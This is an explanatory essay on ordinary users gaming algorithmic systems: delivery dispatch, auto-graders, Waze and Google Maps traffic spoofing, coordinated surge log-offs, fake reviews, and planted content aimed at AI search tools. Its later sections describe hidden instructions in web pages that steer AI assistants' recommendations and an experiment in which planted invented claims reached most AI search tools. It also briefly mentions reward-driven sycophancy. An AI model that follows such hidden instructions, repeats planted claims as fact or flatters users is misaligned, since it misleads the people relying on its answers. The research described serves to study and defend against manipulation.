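# Ordinary Users Who Game AI Systems for Their Own Advantage

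## Self-interested users and how they differ from attackers

In 2020, delivery drivers in the Chicago suburbs hung smartphones in trees outside Whole Foods stores and Amazon delivery stations and synced them with the phones they carried. Amazon's dispatch software offered short-notice jobs to the nearest phones, so a phone in a tree by the door got the offer before one in a car a block away.

Gaming means changing what a system observes to get a better outcome for oneself, without changing what the system is trying to measure. Bloomberg's *Amazon Drivers Are Hanging Smartphones in Trees to Get More Work* (2020) describes an example. The software used a phone's position to estimate how soon a driver could pick up an order. By hanging phones in trees, drivers changed the position it observed without getting any quicker at collecting groceries.

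The definition is close to one that two law professors, Bambauer and Zarsky, give in *The Algorithm Game* (2018). They call what a decision maker wants to know, such as a borrower's ability to repay, the "key characteristic." Nobody can observe it directly, so the decision maker estimates it from proxies, which are observable facts that were associated with it in the past. Gaming is possible because a person can often change the proxy without changing the key characteristic.

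People game many systems for their own advantage. Residents file false accident reports in the navigation app Waze to keep traffic off their street, sellers plant reviews, and job applicants tailor their applications to the software that screens them. Clients give five stars to avoid hurting a worker, though they may gain only a clear conscience. Computer scientists study such behaviour as strategic classification, a branch of machine learning that treats the people behind the data as agents with their own goals.

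### Signal, rule, gain and cost

Every case has four parts. The person controls a signal, which for the drivers was a phone's location. A decision rule turns the signal into an outcome. Amazon's software could locate a phone to within about 20 feet, and it sent offers to nearby drivers. The changed outcome brings a gain, here a delivery route worth about $15. The fourth part is the manipulation cost, meaning the money, time, effort or risk it takes to change the signal. The drivers needed a spare phone, had to put it in a tree, and risked Amazon finding out.

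A seventh-grader in Los Angeles got 50% on his first history assignment on Edgenuity, an online learning platform, less than a second after he submitted it, according to Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades*. His mother, the historian Dana Simmons, realised that software was marking the work and found by trial and error that it rewarded keywords. The boy began to write two proper sentences followed by a list of every term that might apply, and got full marks. He went from an F to an A+ "without learning a thing", Simmons wrote in a post that The Independent quoted. In this case, the signal was the wording of an answer and the manipulation cost was close to nothing. The cost can be almost as low for professionals. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, estimates that rewording a paper's abstract to please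 AI reviewers takes about five minutes and $1.

These cases make gaming look easier than it generally is. Cofone and Strandburg's *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* points out that people can rarely falsify their records in a database. In most settings they can only change the behaviour that the data reflect, and much of that behaviour is hard to change. Proxies also differ in how closely they track the key characteristic. A list of keywords is easy to fake, but a candidate's record in a very similar job is hard to fake without being good at the job.

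### Why the self-interested user is not an adversary

Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores 50 or more. Approval is worth 10 to an applicant, and each point of score costs 1 to fake. An applicant who scores 47 fakes exactly three points, because gaining 10 at a cost of 3 leaves them 7 ahead. An applicant who scores 38 would end up 2 worse off, because faking the 12 points they need costs more than the approval is worth, so they leave their score alone. An applicant who scores 55 also leaves it alone, because they already qualify. Each applicant has chosen a best response, which is the change that yields the largest gain net of cost under the decision rule.

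An adversary in the same setting, able to shift any score by up to twelve points, would be trying to cause mistakes rather than get a loan. It would raise the score of the applicant on 38 to 50, causing a wrongful approval, and lower the score of the applicant on 55 to 49, causing a wrongful refusal. In the conference tutorial *Strategic ML*, Rosenfeld (2024) explains that researchers model an adversary as always changing the input, and by as much as the budget allows, whereas a strategic user changes it only when needed and as little as possible.

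Adversarial training means training a model on the worst small changes an adversary could make to its inputs. Researchers usually set it up as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. In a non-zero-sum game, the two sides' interests can overlap. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) argue in *Adversaries with Incentives* that realistic opponents mostly play non-zero-sum games. Their example is a seller on an online market who wants a product to look better than it is, and never worse.

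If software sorts products into five grades of quality, it can make twenty kinds of error, since it can mistake each grade for any of the other four. An adversary gains from all twenty, while a seller gains only from the ten in which a product is graded too high, so a defender who knows this has half as many errors to guard against. Ehrenberg and colleagues treat the adversary as the limiting case of a self-interested opponent, one who gains from every error. A defence built for that case still works against the seller, but it tends to reduce accuracy on honest inputs in order to prevent attacks that the seller has no reason to make.

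Self-interested users also often need the system to keep working. A driver who puts a phone in a tree to capture delivery offers depends on Amazon's dispatch system to keep matching real orders to real couriers. Customers presumably still received their orders, because the drivers in on the scheme were waiting nearby, but other drivers lost out. In a recommendation service, the user's interests can be even closer to the operator's. In an experiment by Cen and Ilyas, participants who were told that the algorithm learned mainly from "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as much as participants who were told that it learned from viewing time. They were adjusting their behaviour to the rule, and it is hard to see how this harmed anyone.

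Real attackers also weigh gains against losses. *Network Economics*, a lecture on games in security (Loiseau, 2016), models network intrusion as a non-zero-sum game in which the attacker gains if the intrusion goes undetected and loses if it is detected, while monitoring reduces the defender's payoff. One theorem in the lecture shows that rational attackers ignore low-value targets. The driver differs from an intruder in where the gain comes from. An intruder profits from the security failure itself, while the driver profits from one particular outcome, and any harm to Amazon is a side effect. The adversary in the machine-learning literature is a modelling assumption that is useful when a designer knows nothing about what opponents want, but too pessimistic when the designer knows a good deal.

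### Error, improvement, protest, fraud and sabotage

Honest error can produce the same false signal as gaming. A phone with poor reception may report a position outside the shop when its owner is three streets away. But the owner did not cause the error to take advantage of the rule, and another phone's error may be in the opposite direction.

Improvement changes the true quality along with the signal. The driver who actually parks by the door is nearer, and the pupil who studies to raise a test score knows more history. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, turn this into a causal test, in which gaming changes only the prediction and improvement also changes the true target. Their example is a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Applicants who respond by contributing more are improving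 if contributing makes people better programmers, but gaming if good programmers merely happen to contribute more. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, so classifying it requires knowing whether contributing improves skill. Many people also do some of each. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) assumes that people can both game and improve, and that the classifier sees only the features they report.

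Protest instead aims to contest the rule or make it burdensome for the operator. Bambauer and Zarsky count it as gaming. In *The right to game AI-systems*, van den Boom goes further and proposes, as an openly speculative exercise, a right to game in fields such as insurance, health and welfare, arguing that gaming can be a legitimate form of resistance. Protest and personal gain can overlap, as when a claimant gets around a bad rule and collects the benefit.

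Gaming can quickly become fraud, which is deception for gain that the law forbids. A source told Bloomberg that some qualified drivers accepted routes at $18 an hour and paid someone else $10 an hour to drive them. This got around Amazon's requirement that drivers have a valid licence and permission to work in the United States. Other drivers believed that a middleman was selling access to the phones in the trees. The motive in each case was money from deliveries, but lending out a verified identity is more serious than putting a phone in a tree.

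Saboteurs want the system itself to fail, so they are the closest real example of a zero-sum adversary. But the line between sabotage and self-interest is not always clear. Loiseau describes a spammer who disables a spam filter in order to sell something. The spammer sends messages containing every word in the dictionary, the filter learns to classify ordinary mail as spam, and the user gives up and switches it off. The attack worked with control of only 1% of the training data.

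The word "gaming" also carries a judgement, usually the operator's, as Miller and colleagues concede. Cofone and Strandburg object only to gaming that makes a proxy less informative, and they count some strategic behaviour as beneficial because it corrects the algorithm's mistakes. If a pupil's honest answer deserved better than 50%, for example, adding a few keywords moved the mark closer to what the answer deserved. The definition used here does not settle whether a person who games a system is wrong to do it.

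### Threat models and Goodhart's law

In a threat model, security engineers write down their assumptions about who may manipulate a system, what they want, what they can change, and how much effort or money it would take. Loiseau's lecture sorts attackers by how much they know and by whether they can alter the data a system learns from or only the inputs to a finished system. Rosenfeld asks what people want, what they know and what they can do. The Amazon drivers wanted more offers, knew or guessed that distance mattered, and could move a phone, for example by leaving it in a tree. A threat model that listed only intruders would have missed them, because they didn't need to break into anything.

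Goodhart's law is the general reason to expect some users to game AI systems for their own advantage. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975, after central banks adopted monetary measures as targets and the measures broke down. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) applies this original version to prediction models. Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

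How badly the measure fails depends on the gap between measure and goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, M = G + ξ. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, Goodhart's law is weak. If extreme discrepancies are common enough, with a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, the correlation between measure and goal turns negative among the highest values of M, so a higher measure goes with a lower goal. For gaming, this suggests that a ranking can remain useful when many people exaggerate a little, but still fail at the top because a few exaggerate enormously.

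The same problem arises when developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first collect preferences by showing people two answers to the same question and asking them to pick the better one. They then train a second model, the reward model, to score the preferred answers higher than the rejected ones. Finally, they have the language model produce new answers and adjust it towards those the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Raters' choices therefore affect the answers other people get. This process can go wrong in two ways. Raters may report something other than their honest judgement, and because the reward model only approximates what people value, training may favour answers that score well without being good. In the opinion essay *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack,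 and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) blames the pursuit of user approval and similar metrics for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

### How small acts add up

One misplaced phone costs Amazon almost nothing. A shared incentive causes more trouble because it makes people err in the same direction. Suppose a thousand people each report a number that is off by 1, with each error equally likely to be too high or too low at random. The errors mostly cancel, and the average is typically wrong by about 0.03. If all thousand report high because they have a reason to, the average is wrong by 1, and collecting more reports will not help.

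Shared incentives also lead users to spread their methods. Simmons posted the keyword recipe publicly for other Edgenuity pupils, and more than 20,000 American schools were using the platform six months into the pandemic, according to Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system*. Some pupils found that copying the question into the answer box was enough. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) criticises the usual models for assuming that each user knows the classifier perfectly and computes a best response, and for neglecting the many rounds in which users and institutions adapt to each other. Copying a trick is much easier than calculating a best response, so a trick can spread well beyond the users who could have found it themselves.

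Hennessy and Goodhart show how a whole population can keep manipulating a score after doing so has stopped benefiting anyone. A statistician fits a scoring formula to honest data and then publishes it. Suppose the formula gives some fact about a person a weight of 2, and a person who misstates that fact by an amount a loses a²/2. The best response is to misstate it by 2, which raises the score by 4 for a loss of 2. Everyone faces the same choice, so every score rises by 4. The statistician can subtract 4 from all of them and predict as well as before. But a person who stopped misstating the fact would avoid the loss of 2 and score 4 lower, so everyone continues.

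That correction works only if everyone is equally willing and able to game the system. Bambauer and Zarsky note that some groups are less so than others, and where people differ, a flat deduction of 4 does the most harm to those who never misstated anything. Amazon's correction also seems to have been blunt. Inverse's *Amazon wasted no time in squashing delivery drivers' hack* reports that drivers who had used the trick got less work afterwards and people further away got more offers. If Amazon did this by giving distance less weight for everybody, a driver who had been waiting honestly in the car park lost work as well.

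## False signals in navigation and ride-hailing apps

Amazon relied on each driver's own phone for the driver's location. A navigation app usually gets signals from many phones on the same road, so one person's false signal is mixed with true signals from people who have no reason to send the same false one. Waze, which Google owns, has long argued that this makes its map nearly impossible to fool. The argument holds on busy streets but not on empty ones. Having many phones also does little to protect Uber and Lyft, whose drivers can all gain from sending the same false signal.

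### How the app estimates speed

Waze collects most of its data passively, calculating average speeds from the phones of people who drive with the app open. Users can also report accidents, closures, police and other hazards. Google Maps uses similar data. According to SlashGear's *How Do Apps Like Waze & Google Maps Avoid Traffic Jams*, Google compares the speeds of phones on a road with each other and with past speeds there, and shows a jam when the phones are moving much more slowly than usual.

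A navigation app estimates how long each route will take and recommends the fastest. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) found in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* that Waze reroutes drivers around a jam only when the detour is quicker than staying in it. A resident who wants fewer cars outside can therefore submit a false report with a few taps, or fake slow traffic by moving a phone slowly along the street.

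### Los Angeles and Takoma Park

In 2014, commuters avoiding Interstate 405 in Los Angeles were filling the narrow streets beside it, and residents talked of reporting phony crashes to Waze to keep them away. Rogers (2014) interviewed angry residents for the Associated Press story *People finding their 'waze' to once-hidden streets*. Most said they had heard of someone doing it, but none admitted to it, and months later the cars were still there. Gizmodo's *Is It Really Possible To Trick Waze* also found no resident to confirm the story. The Los Angeles evidence is hearsay, and it shows more clearly that residents had a motive to file false reports than that anyone filed them.

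Roadworks in Takoma Park, Maryland, sent several hundred extra cars an hour down Timothy Connor's street, according to the Daily Herald's *Traffic-weary homeowners and Waze are at war, again*. Connor, a water engineer, had read about the Californian tactic, and every rush hour for two weeks he reported a wreck, a speed trap or some other blockage. "It didn't do much," he said, and then his reports stopped appearing on the map. Traffic eased when the roadworks ended, but it stayed three or four times heavier than before they began. Portland, Oregon, had more success by changing the road itself. The city put barrels across parts of a street with the same problem, and the apps soon stopped sending drivers there.

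Julie Mossler, Waze's head of communications, said the next ten people to drive down a street would cancel a false report, knowingly or not. She told Gizmodo that the algorithm also gives more weight to long-time users and treats a phone that isn't moving with the traffic as parked. Waze suspends users it suspects of tampering.

Connor's experience fits this reply. If 300 cars an hour used his street and only one in five had Waze open, ten Waze users would have passed in the ten minutes after each false report. That would explain why his reports had little effect even before Waze blocked them, although one man's impression of the traffic is weak evidence.

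### How many honest cars it takes

Suppose a navigation app estimates the speed on a street by taking a plain average across phones. If ten cars drive down the street at 30 mph while one phone falsely appears to be standing still, the average is 300/11, or about 27 mph, which would hardly affect anyone's route. With only one car, the average falls to 15 mph. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Waze began to show congestion at that speed on a residential road with a 25 mph limit. With no cars, the false signal is the only data, so the estimate is zero.

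If someone carries the phone along the street at 3 mph so that Waze does not treat it as parked, the three estimates change little, to 27.5, 16.5 and 3 mph.

Waze did not use a plain average, however. Wang and colleagues sent groups of slow and fast simulated cars past the same point, compared the speeds that Waze displayed, and inferred this formula:

S = (S_major × n_major + S_mean × n_minor) / (n_major + n_minor)

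Here n_major and n_minor are the numbers of cars in the larger and smaller groups, S_major is the speed of the larger group, and S_mean is the plain average. With ten honest cars and one stationary phone, the formula gives 29.8 mph, compared with a plain average of 27.3 mph, so the false signal has almost no effect. But the formula favours whichever group is larger. With two stationary phones and one honest car, the plain average is 10 mph and the formula gives 3.3 mph.

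A reader commenting on Schneier's *Waze Data Poisoning* (2016) pointed out a further weakness. If Waze accepts a false closure, it sends drivers elsewhere, and then nobody comes by to disprove it. The problem is limited, because neighbours still drive home with the app open. Wang and colleagues also found that a false jam disappeared after 25 to 30 minutes if no other cars came, so the resident would have to keep renewing it.

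The drivers Connor wanted to divert from his busy street also corrected his false reports. False signals last longest on quiet streets, where fewer drivers pass to correct them, but residents there also have the least traffic to divert.

### Simulated cars and a cart of phones

Wang and colleagues tested the quiet-street case with software that imitated phones in cars. They chose remote roads, worked mostly between 3 and 5 in the morning, and stopped if a real Waze user came near. One slow simulated car created a false jam on every empty road they tried, including 18 roads in five American states and British Columbia. A false accident or closure stayed on the map for about 30 minutes, unless two users in a row marked it "not there". Google Maps also showed false accidents, but not false jams.

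In one test, three slow simulated cars returned every ten minutes while two fast ones stood in for honest drivers, and Waze showed a jam for the whole 50 minutes. In another, 1,000 simulated cars moved along a Texas highway at 15 mph. The jam appeared after five minutes and remained for the rest of the hour. Once speeds returned to normal, Waze cleared a jam within two to five minutes.

These experiments show that false signals could change Waze's map, and that enough of them could outweigh accurate signals from a few real cars. They do not show that a resident could outweigh the signals from rush-hour traffic, because the researchers avoided real drivers. Few residents could run a thousand simulated cars. As a defence, Wang and colleagues proposed that phones occasionally use short-range Wi-Fi to confirm that they are near one another. A simulated phone cannot do this with a stranger's real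 phone.

In *Google Maps Hacks*, the Berlin artist Simon Weckert (2020) describes pulling 99 smartphones through the streets in a handcart, which turned a green street red on Google Maps. 9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams* at first warned that the video might be fake. Google then explained that it normally treats a large number of devices running Maps in one place as evidence of a jam, and joked that it hadn't "quite cracked traveling by wagon". MyNorthwest's *Can Seattleites reporting phony accidents fool Google Maps?* concluded from Weckert's stunt that a large number of phones would be enough to make a false closure appear, although a Waze spokesperson had once said it would take an army of people.

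Weckert's own account makes the trick look much weaker. The phones had to keep moving, and he often had to pull the cart up and down the same street before a jam appeared. When just one other vehicle using Maps drove past, the map showed normal traffic again. The average speed of 99 phones at 3 mph and one car at 30 mph is 3.3 mph, so if Weckert is right, Google gave the passing car far more weight than a simple average would. This makes sense, because a car can't drive at normal speed through a real jam.

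The trick also takes a lot of work for someone who only wants a quieter street. Weckert spent more than a year gathering the phones, according to Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020). Other people later repeated the trick, once with only 20 phones, but a resident would still have to walk the phones up and down the road every rush hour.

### Navigation safeguards in 2026

Waze's current rules make a lone false report less useful than it was in Connor's day. A closure report changes the reporter's own route at once, but according to Waze's *Report road closures*, it appears on the map only after more users report the same closure. Waze removes the closure when people start driving on the road again. Waze's *Report traffic* advises users to report no more than about once a minute. If Waze suspects someone of excessive reporting, it blocks them for 24 hours, then for 7 days, then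 for 30. These limits work better against one persistent resident than against several neighbours who each send a single report.

Official partners can tell Waze to ignore live traffic when they enter a road closure, according to Waze's *Inform drivers of large-scale unplanned disruptions*. The option is for a closed road beside an open lane, where phones in the open lane would make the closed road look busy, so Waze has to trust the partner instead of the traffic data.

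Google has also begun to show Waze reports in Google Maps, where users can confirm or dismiss them (Android Central, *Google Maps is getting smarter with Waze's help*). This lets a false report reach more drivers, though it also lets more drivers reject it. Google Maps normally deletes a report that nobody confirms. In October 2026 these deletions stopped working in parts of the United States, and McNeal (2026), in *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away*, found alerts that had stayed up for hours or days. The cause seems to have been a software fault rather than gaming, but a false report made during the fault could have stayed up just as long.

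In *The 5 Biggest Issues With Waze's Police Sighting Feature*, deCourville (2026) notes that places with few users remain the most vulnerable to false signals. deCourville also mentions reports from March 2026 that a police department had added its own police markers to a stretch of road. Residents also still have a motive to send false signals. In November 2026, a homeowner in Southfield, near Detroit, could not get navigation apps to stop sending drivers across his front lawn (Kast and Oldani, 2026, *Southfield homeowner says GPS apps are sending drivers across his front lawn*).

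### Drivers who log off together

Uber and Lyft use surge pricing, which raises fares when riders outnumber available drivers. The apps count drivers who are online, so drivers can create an apparent shortage by logging off. In 2019, drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, told the local television station WJLA that they did this several times a night. The station's report, *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*, describes 120 to 150 drivers in a parking lot who switched off their apps for a minute or two and came back when the fare had risen. The drivers never left the lot, so the real supply had not changed. One driver said that they switched off their apps five minutes before a plane landed and that the surge reached $10, $12 or sometimes $19 (Youn, 2019, *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia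 airport*).

The drivers said they manipulated prices because Uber was taking 35% to 40% of fares. Lyft answered that most of its drivers earned about $20 an hour and that it could remove those who manipulated prices. Uber said the practice was neither widespread nor permitted and that the company had technical safeguards.

The practice predates the airport story. Sophos News (2017) reported that researchers from Warwick Business School and New York University interviewed drivers in London and New York and studied 1,012 posts on a drivers' forum. The researchers found drivers urging each other to stay logged off until a surge, but the effect on fares was unclear. In Digital Trends' *Uber drivers reportedly triggering higher fares through Surge Club*, drivers said artificial surges were happening across the United States, but nobody had measured how often.

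Prices provide stronger evidence of driver coordination. *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (Schröder, Storch and colleagues, 2020) compared evening price surges at Washington's Reagan National Airport with the passenger capacity of arriving planes and found no apparent correlation. It also examined 137 routes in 59 urban areas and found similar repeated surges in several places, including Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago and Chennai. The study could not observe drivers logging off, so outside Washington the price pattern suggests coordination but does not prove it.

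Their model explains why a driver would join in. Suppose two drivers are waiting for an average of 1.5 riders, the normal fare is $10, and a surge can add at most $12.

| What the drivers do | Fare | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay online | $10 | $7.50 each |
| One logs off | $14 | $14 for the driver online, $7 for the other |
| Both log off, then return | $22 | $16.50 each |

A driver who logs off alone loses 50 cents, but if both log off, neither gains by going back online. The drivers therefore need to trust each other, which is easier when they are all waiting in one parking lot. With 1.8 riders, a driver gains by logging off even if the other stays online. With 1.2 riders and a maximum surge of $5, each driver does better by staying online whatever the other does, so the scheme fails.

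A driver who stays online weakens the false signal by supplying a true one, as a passing car does on Waze. The passing car corrects the map without anyone choosing to do so, whereas this driver has to choose to stay online and may give up money by doing it.

Uber responded to the airport reports by capping the surge. Schröder and colleagues recorded prices after the cap, between 31 May and 25 June 2019, and still found repeated surges, all reaching the same maximum. They argue in the preprint that a cap can backfire where riders are sensitive to price, because a smaller surge drives fewer riders away and so makes logging off less risky for drivers.

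Other researchers have looked for better remedies for coordinated log-offs. *Driver collusion in ride-hailing platforms*, by Tripathy, Bai and Heese, models the practice and considers bonuses among other remedies. *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (2022) recommends price floors, which stop fares from falling low enough to make logging off worthwhile. It also finds that where drivers and riders are plentiful, joint log-offs can lower drivers' total pay even though no single driver would gain by opting out.

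Drivers in the European Union may soon know more about the rules they are responding to. A directive that member states must put into national law by December 2026 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their automated decisions, including those on pay. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (Wang and Fielbaum, 2026) simulated 500 drivers in Manhattan, using language models instructed to maximise each driver's income. The models declined about 80% of the platform's paid offers to move to another area when they did not know its rules, and about 25% when they did. Disclosure made the simulated drivers more cooperative, but the experiment tested only offers to relocate, and the models, unlike drivers who meet in the same parking lot every night, had no memory with which to learn to collude.

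## Manipulated reviews, search results and chatbot recommendations

On a busy street, passing drivers correct a false traffic report without meaning to. Honest customers similarly dilute a hotel or restaurant's fake reviews by posting genuine ones. This protection is weaker because a fake review can stay up for years, while a false jam on Waze soon clears if nobody renews it, and because a business can post fake reviews of its rivals as well as itself.

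A business can plant a claim in a review, an article or a forum comment, and a ranking system then determines who sees it. On a review site, the buyer reads the post directly. With an AI search tool, a language model first uses several pages to write a single answer, so the buyer may receive the business's own claim as a chatbot's advice.

### Hotel reviews on two travel sites

Fake reviews are hard to count because their writers try to make them look genuine. In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) measured them without deciding whether any particular review was fake, by comparing reviews of the same hotels on two travel sites. Anyone could post on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months. A fake review on Expedia therefore cost the price of a room and left a credit card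 record.

A gap between the two sites is weak evidence by itself, because they may attract different travellers, so the researchers checked whether the gap was widest where hotels had the most to gain from cheating. They expected independent hotels whose owners had few properties to cheat more than chain hotels whose owners had many, because one exposed fake could damage the reputation of all an owner's hotels. They also expected hotels to attack others competing for the same guests, so they looked at neighbours within half a kilometre.

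For each of 2,931 hotels, researchers subtracted the share of five-star reviews on Expedia from the share on TripAdvisor, and did the same for one- and two-star reviews. They then compared hotels with different owners and neighbours, controlling for official star rating, age, type of location and other characteristics. The gap in five-star shares was 2.4 percentage points larger for independent hotels than for chain hotels, and 3.1 points larger for hotels with small owners than for hotels with large ones. For a hotel with the average of 120 TripAdvisor reviews, the two effects together amount to about seven extra five-star reviews.

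A hotel near an independent hotel with a small owner had a gap in bad reviews 4.7 points larger than that of a hotel with no neighbour, or about six extra bad reviews.

The bad reviews are more convincing evidence than the good ones. TripAdvisor's users might like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do, which would explain the extra five-star reviews, but it is much harder to see why they would dislike a hotel because of who owns the one down the road. A hotel's own ownership also made no significant difference to its bad reviews, and its neighbours made no significant difference to its good ones. Self-interest predicts this pattern, because hotel owners have no reason to criticise their own hotels or praise rivals, whereas an adversary trying to ruin TripAdvisor might post both kinds of review.

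The method can only measure differences between hotels, so if every hotel had posted ten fake reviews of itself, it would not have detected them.

### Restaurant reviews that Yelp filtered

Yelp's software had filtered roughly 16% of restaurant reviews as suspicious, and in *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) used these as a proxy for fraud. The filtered reviews were more extreme than the others, whether positive or negative, and became much more common over time.

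Restaurants were more likely to cheat when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. One fake five-star review lifts a three-star average to 3.4 if a restaurant has four reviews, but only to 3.02 if it has a hundred, which helps explain this pattern. Much as with the hotels, chain restaurants cheated less, and restaurants that faced more competition received more fake negative reviews.

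These results depend on Yelp's filter, and Zervas told Harvard's student newspaper, The Crimson, that the filter may misclassify reviews. A filter that was harsher on little-known restaurants would produce part of the same pattern. Luca and Zervas therefore also studied businesses that Yelp had caught in a sting soliciting fake reviews, and found support for their main results. Mayzlin and colleagues didn't use a filter in their hotel study, so its agreement with these results is further support.

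Luca had earlier found that one more star on Yelp raised a restaurant's revenue by 5% to 9%, The Crimson reported. For a restaurant that takes in $1 million a year, that is at least $50,000. Mayzlin and colleagues found people on the website Fiverr offering to write hotel reviews for $5 each.

Whether fake reviews lead buyers to worse choices depends partly on who posts them. In Mayzlin's 2006 model, makers of worse products spend more on fake reviews, so buyers choose badly. Dellarocas showed in the same year that makers of better products may spend more, and that their fakes then steer buyers towards the better product. In both models, the harm shrinks as more people post honest reviews.

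Language models have since made fakes much easier to write. In March 2026, China's annual televised consumer-rights show exposed software that wrote more than ten articles about a nonexistent product in a few minutes (古廿, 2026, *从9.9投毒到千元承诺包，AI的榜一大哥谁都能当？*, on the Chinese news site Huxiu). The articles, which were intended for AI search tools, contained exaggerated specifications and invented reviews, and presented the product as first in its industry.

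### From a web page to an answer

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI search tool answers a question. The tool turns the question into search queries, a search engine returns candidate pages, a ranking model scores them, and a language model writes an answer from the passages that remain, usually with links. Most pages drop out along the way. In a test described in *Explaining GEO* (Rijo, 2026), ChatGPT cited only 3.1% of the 3,554 pages it retrieved.

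Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means shaping web content so that AI search tools retrieve it, cite it or name the product it describes. Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term in a 2024 paper that tested ways of rewriting a page. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding citations to a page in fifth place raised its presence in the answer by up to 115%.

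Such figures overstate the effect of rewriting. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) points out that most GEO experiments give the rewritten page directly to the language model, without testing whether a search engine would still find it. When researchers tested common rewrites in a laboratory version of AI search, adding statistics or quotations did little to increase citations, although fixes aimed at a page's particular problems helped more (Southern, 2026, *Adding Stats & Quotes Barely Moved AI Citations, Study Finds*).

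GEO also differs from older search spam in where people publish. A spammer trying to rank a page highly on Google generally had to run or hack websites and build links to them, and then needed people to click. *GEOHunter* (2026) explains that a GEO article only has to be among the pages the tool retrieves. Its author can post it on a site the tool already treats as reliable, and no person has to read it.

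Few users look beyond an AI answer. According to 古廿, the Pew Research Center found that people clicked on an ordinary search result 8% of the time when Google showed an AI summary and 15% of the time when it did not.

### Clear writing, planted claims and hidden instructions

Much of what companies call GEO is genuine improvement, not gaming. Suppose a company that makes rain jackets moves the price and waterproof rating to the top of its page and explains them in plain words. The page is now easier for both customers and language models to use, which makes it a better source.

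A planted claim, such as an invented test result or praise from an employee posing as a customer, changes the evidence about a product without changing the product. The employee's praise can mislead readers even if it is accurate, because it appears to be independent. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) presents a method for rewriting pages and treats fabricated citations and unsupported claims as misuse. Its instructions to the rewriting model forbid invented quotations, made-up sources and numbers that nobody can verify.

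A business does not always know what others claim on its behalf. 古廿 describes a logistics company, founded in 2024, that hired a GEO provider. The provider mass-produced articles falsely claiming that the company was celebrating its tenth anniversary and had a factory of more than 200 square metres.

Hidden instructions tell a language model what to recommend and are placed where a human reader is unlikely to notice them. Unlike planted claims, which work if the model accepts them as evidence, they work only if the model follows text it was supposed to summarise. Virji (2026), in *The Grounding Wars Are Coming*, warns marketers and buyers that such instructions are already influencing which vendors AI assistants pick.

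### An invented concept and an invented product

Liu and colleagues at Fudan University in China tested how far planted claims get without hidden instructions. To learn where to post, they first put the same 120 questions to ten AI search tools in March 2026 and recorded which websites the answers cited. Wenxin, a Chinese tool, took 71% of its citations from the 20 sites it cited most, while DeepSeek took 21% from its top 20. On average, ordinary users could publish on eight of the ten sites that a tool cited most.

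The researchers then wrote about a concept and a product they had made up, and an opinion on a subject people already discussed. They posted an article on each to nine websites and questioned all ten tools every day for a week. Every article contained distinctive phrases or numbers so the researchers could tell when an answer repeated its content.

Eight of the ten tools cited the invented concept within seven days. They included ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok and Perplexity. The other two topics did much worse:

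| Topic | Tools that cited the articles | Answers citing them | Answers repeating planted details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on an existing subject | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages count only answers a tool gave on or after the day it first cited the articles. Across all 1,004 answers in the week, 17.5% cited an article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail. DeepSeek did neither on any topic.

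The product is the most relevant test for a seller, and it mostly failed. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that only three tools cited it, all of them Chinese. The four tools built mainly around the English-language web cited the concept but not the product, and only Perplexity cited the opinion.

Nobody had written about the invented product either, so a lack of competing pages about it was not enough. The likely reason is that a shopper's question also brings up pages about real products, while there are no other pages to find about a made-up concept. Liu and colleagues caution that the topics differed in several ways, so their experiment can't isolate the cause.

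Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a case in which ChatGPT preferred a researcher's made-up deodorant brand to real ones. This single case shows that such manipulation is possible, but not how often a seller would succeed.

The Fudan team repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including products, foods and places, and made three posts about each. For nine of the topics, at least one answer cited a post or repeated a planted detail. Across all ten tools, 32.4% of answers cited a post. The first result was therefore not a fluke, although the researchers had again chosen subjects with little competition.

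Where the researchers posted mattered more than how much they posted. In each of five matched comparisons, a single article on a site that the tools often cited appeared in answers before a similar article on a site they rarely cited. On rarely cited sites, it took at least 20 posts to get any result. Forty posts on the researchers' own WordPress site got no citations in a week.

On Sohu, one favoured site, citations rose from 24 to 128 as the number of articles increased from 1 to 20. But each number of articles was tested with a different invented topic, so the topics may explain some of the difference.

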